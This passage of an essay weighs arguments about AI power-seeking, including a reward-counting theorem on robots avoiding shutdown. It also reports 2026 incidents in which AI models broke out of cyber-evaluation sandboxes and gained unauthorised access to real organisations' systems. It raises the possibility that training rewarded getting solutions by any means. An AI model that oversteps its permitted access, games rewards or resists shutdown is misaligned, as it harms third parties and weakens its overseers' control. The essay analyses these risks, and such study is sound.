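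- Some things, such as power, would help agents to reach a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but the philosopher also values fairness and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. The chess robot that also cared about its owners' wishes is a similar case. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. Thorstad finds that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree the catastrophic claim requires, and that many depend on very simple systems.

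Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power, and Thorstad examines a theorem of this kind by Alexander Turner and co-workers, which is based on counting reward functions. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, each of which is a reward function. Switching off has the highest value in two of them and staying on is better in the other four, so most of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

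But a particular robot has one reward function, and we can't tell from the count which one its training will produce. Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how designers describe shutdown. In one version, the "off" state is replaced with a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can never leave. If all twelve outcomes have different values, the best one is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most robots will choose Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible robot would value all ten states about equally. That is probably right, but it means that counting states is not a good way to predict what robots will do.

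I find Thorstad less convincing on language models. The paper argues that any current model can explain why collecting keys while ignoring chests is a mistake, and so is unlikely to make it. But a model's ability to explain a mistake is only weak evidence that it will avoid it. Some models trained on questions whose answer was always A still reasoned their way to the right option but then chose A. The agents with notes about speed could presumably also have explained why someone should verify a large payment.

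The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Training can give systems goals nobody intended, as Pierucci and colleagues maintain, but every known example is far too mild to show that such systems would try to take control. Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. The review suggests that current systems are not yet sophisticated enough for it. That may be true, but if so, the absence of examples cannot count against the theory.

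### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that they reached a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

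Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations, but the companies' accounts suggest that the models had not formed a goal of their own. OpenAI said that its models were looking for a solution to the problem in the test. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three Claude models wrongly assumed that they were still inside a simulation. If so, they were still pursuing the goal they had been given when they mistakenly attacked real organisations.

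On this reading, the models found an unforeseen way to achieve an assigned goal. Getting out of the test environment was at most an instrumental goal, the kind a planner with fixed weights can form in a new situation.

Another possibility, which the companies' descriptions do not exclude, is that training rewarded models for correct solutions regardless of how they got them. "Solve the problem within the rules" and "get the solution by any means" would then have earned much the same reward, just as going to the coin and going to the right-hand end did. A model that learned the second goal would have had the wrong goal since training, and the gap in the test environment would only have revealed it.

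Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by repeating the tests in a sealed copy of the outside network. They could tell the model that a target is real and off limits. If the model then stops, the false belief was probably the cause. If it continues, but stops when a solution from outside no longer counts, it is probably pursuing the solution by any means. If it keeps breaking into other systems across many different assignments when doing so doesn't help with any task, the best explanation would be that it has a goal of its own.

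The published accounts describe nothing like that last pattern. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction about models that lied or blackmailed people in staged experiments. It classes these as strategic behaviour in the service of an assigned or learned objective. It treats as unproven the claim that models can develop a stable objective of undermining human control, as opposed to a strategy that depends on the context.

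The right remedy depends on the explanation. Clearer information about which systems are real would help a model that was mistaken about where it was, but a model with its own goal of getting the solution from anywhere would need different training. CSIS also recommends containment, such as limiting an agent's permissions and isolating high-risk systems. Better containment would have helped in either case, because both kinds of model would have needed a way out of the test environment.
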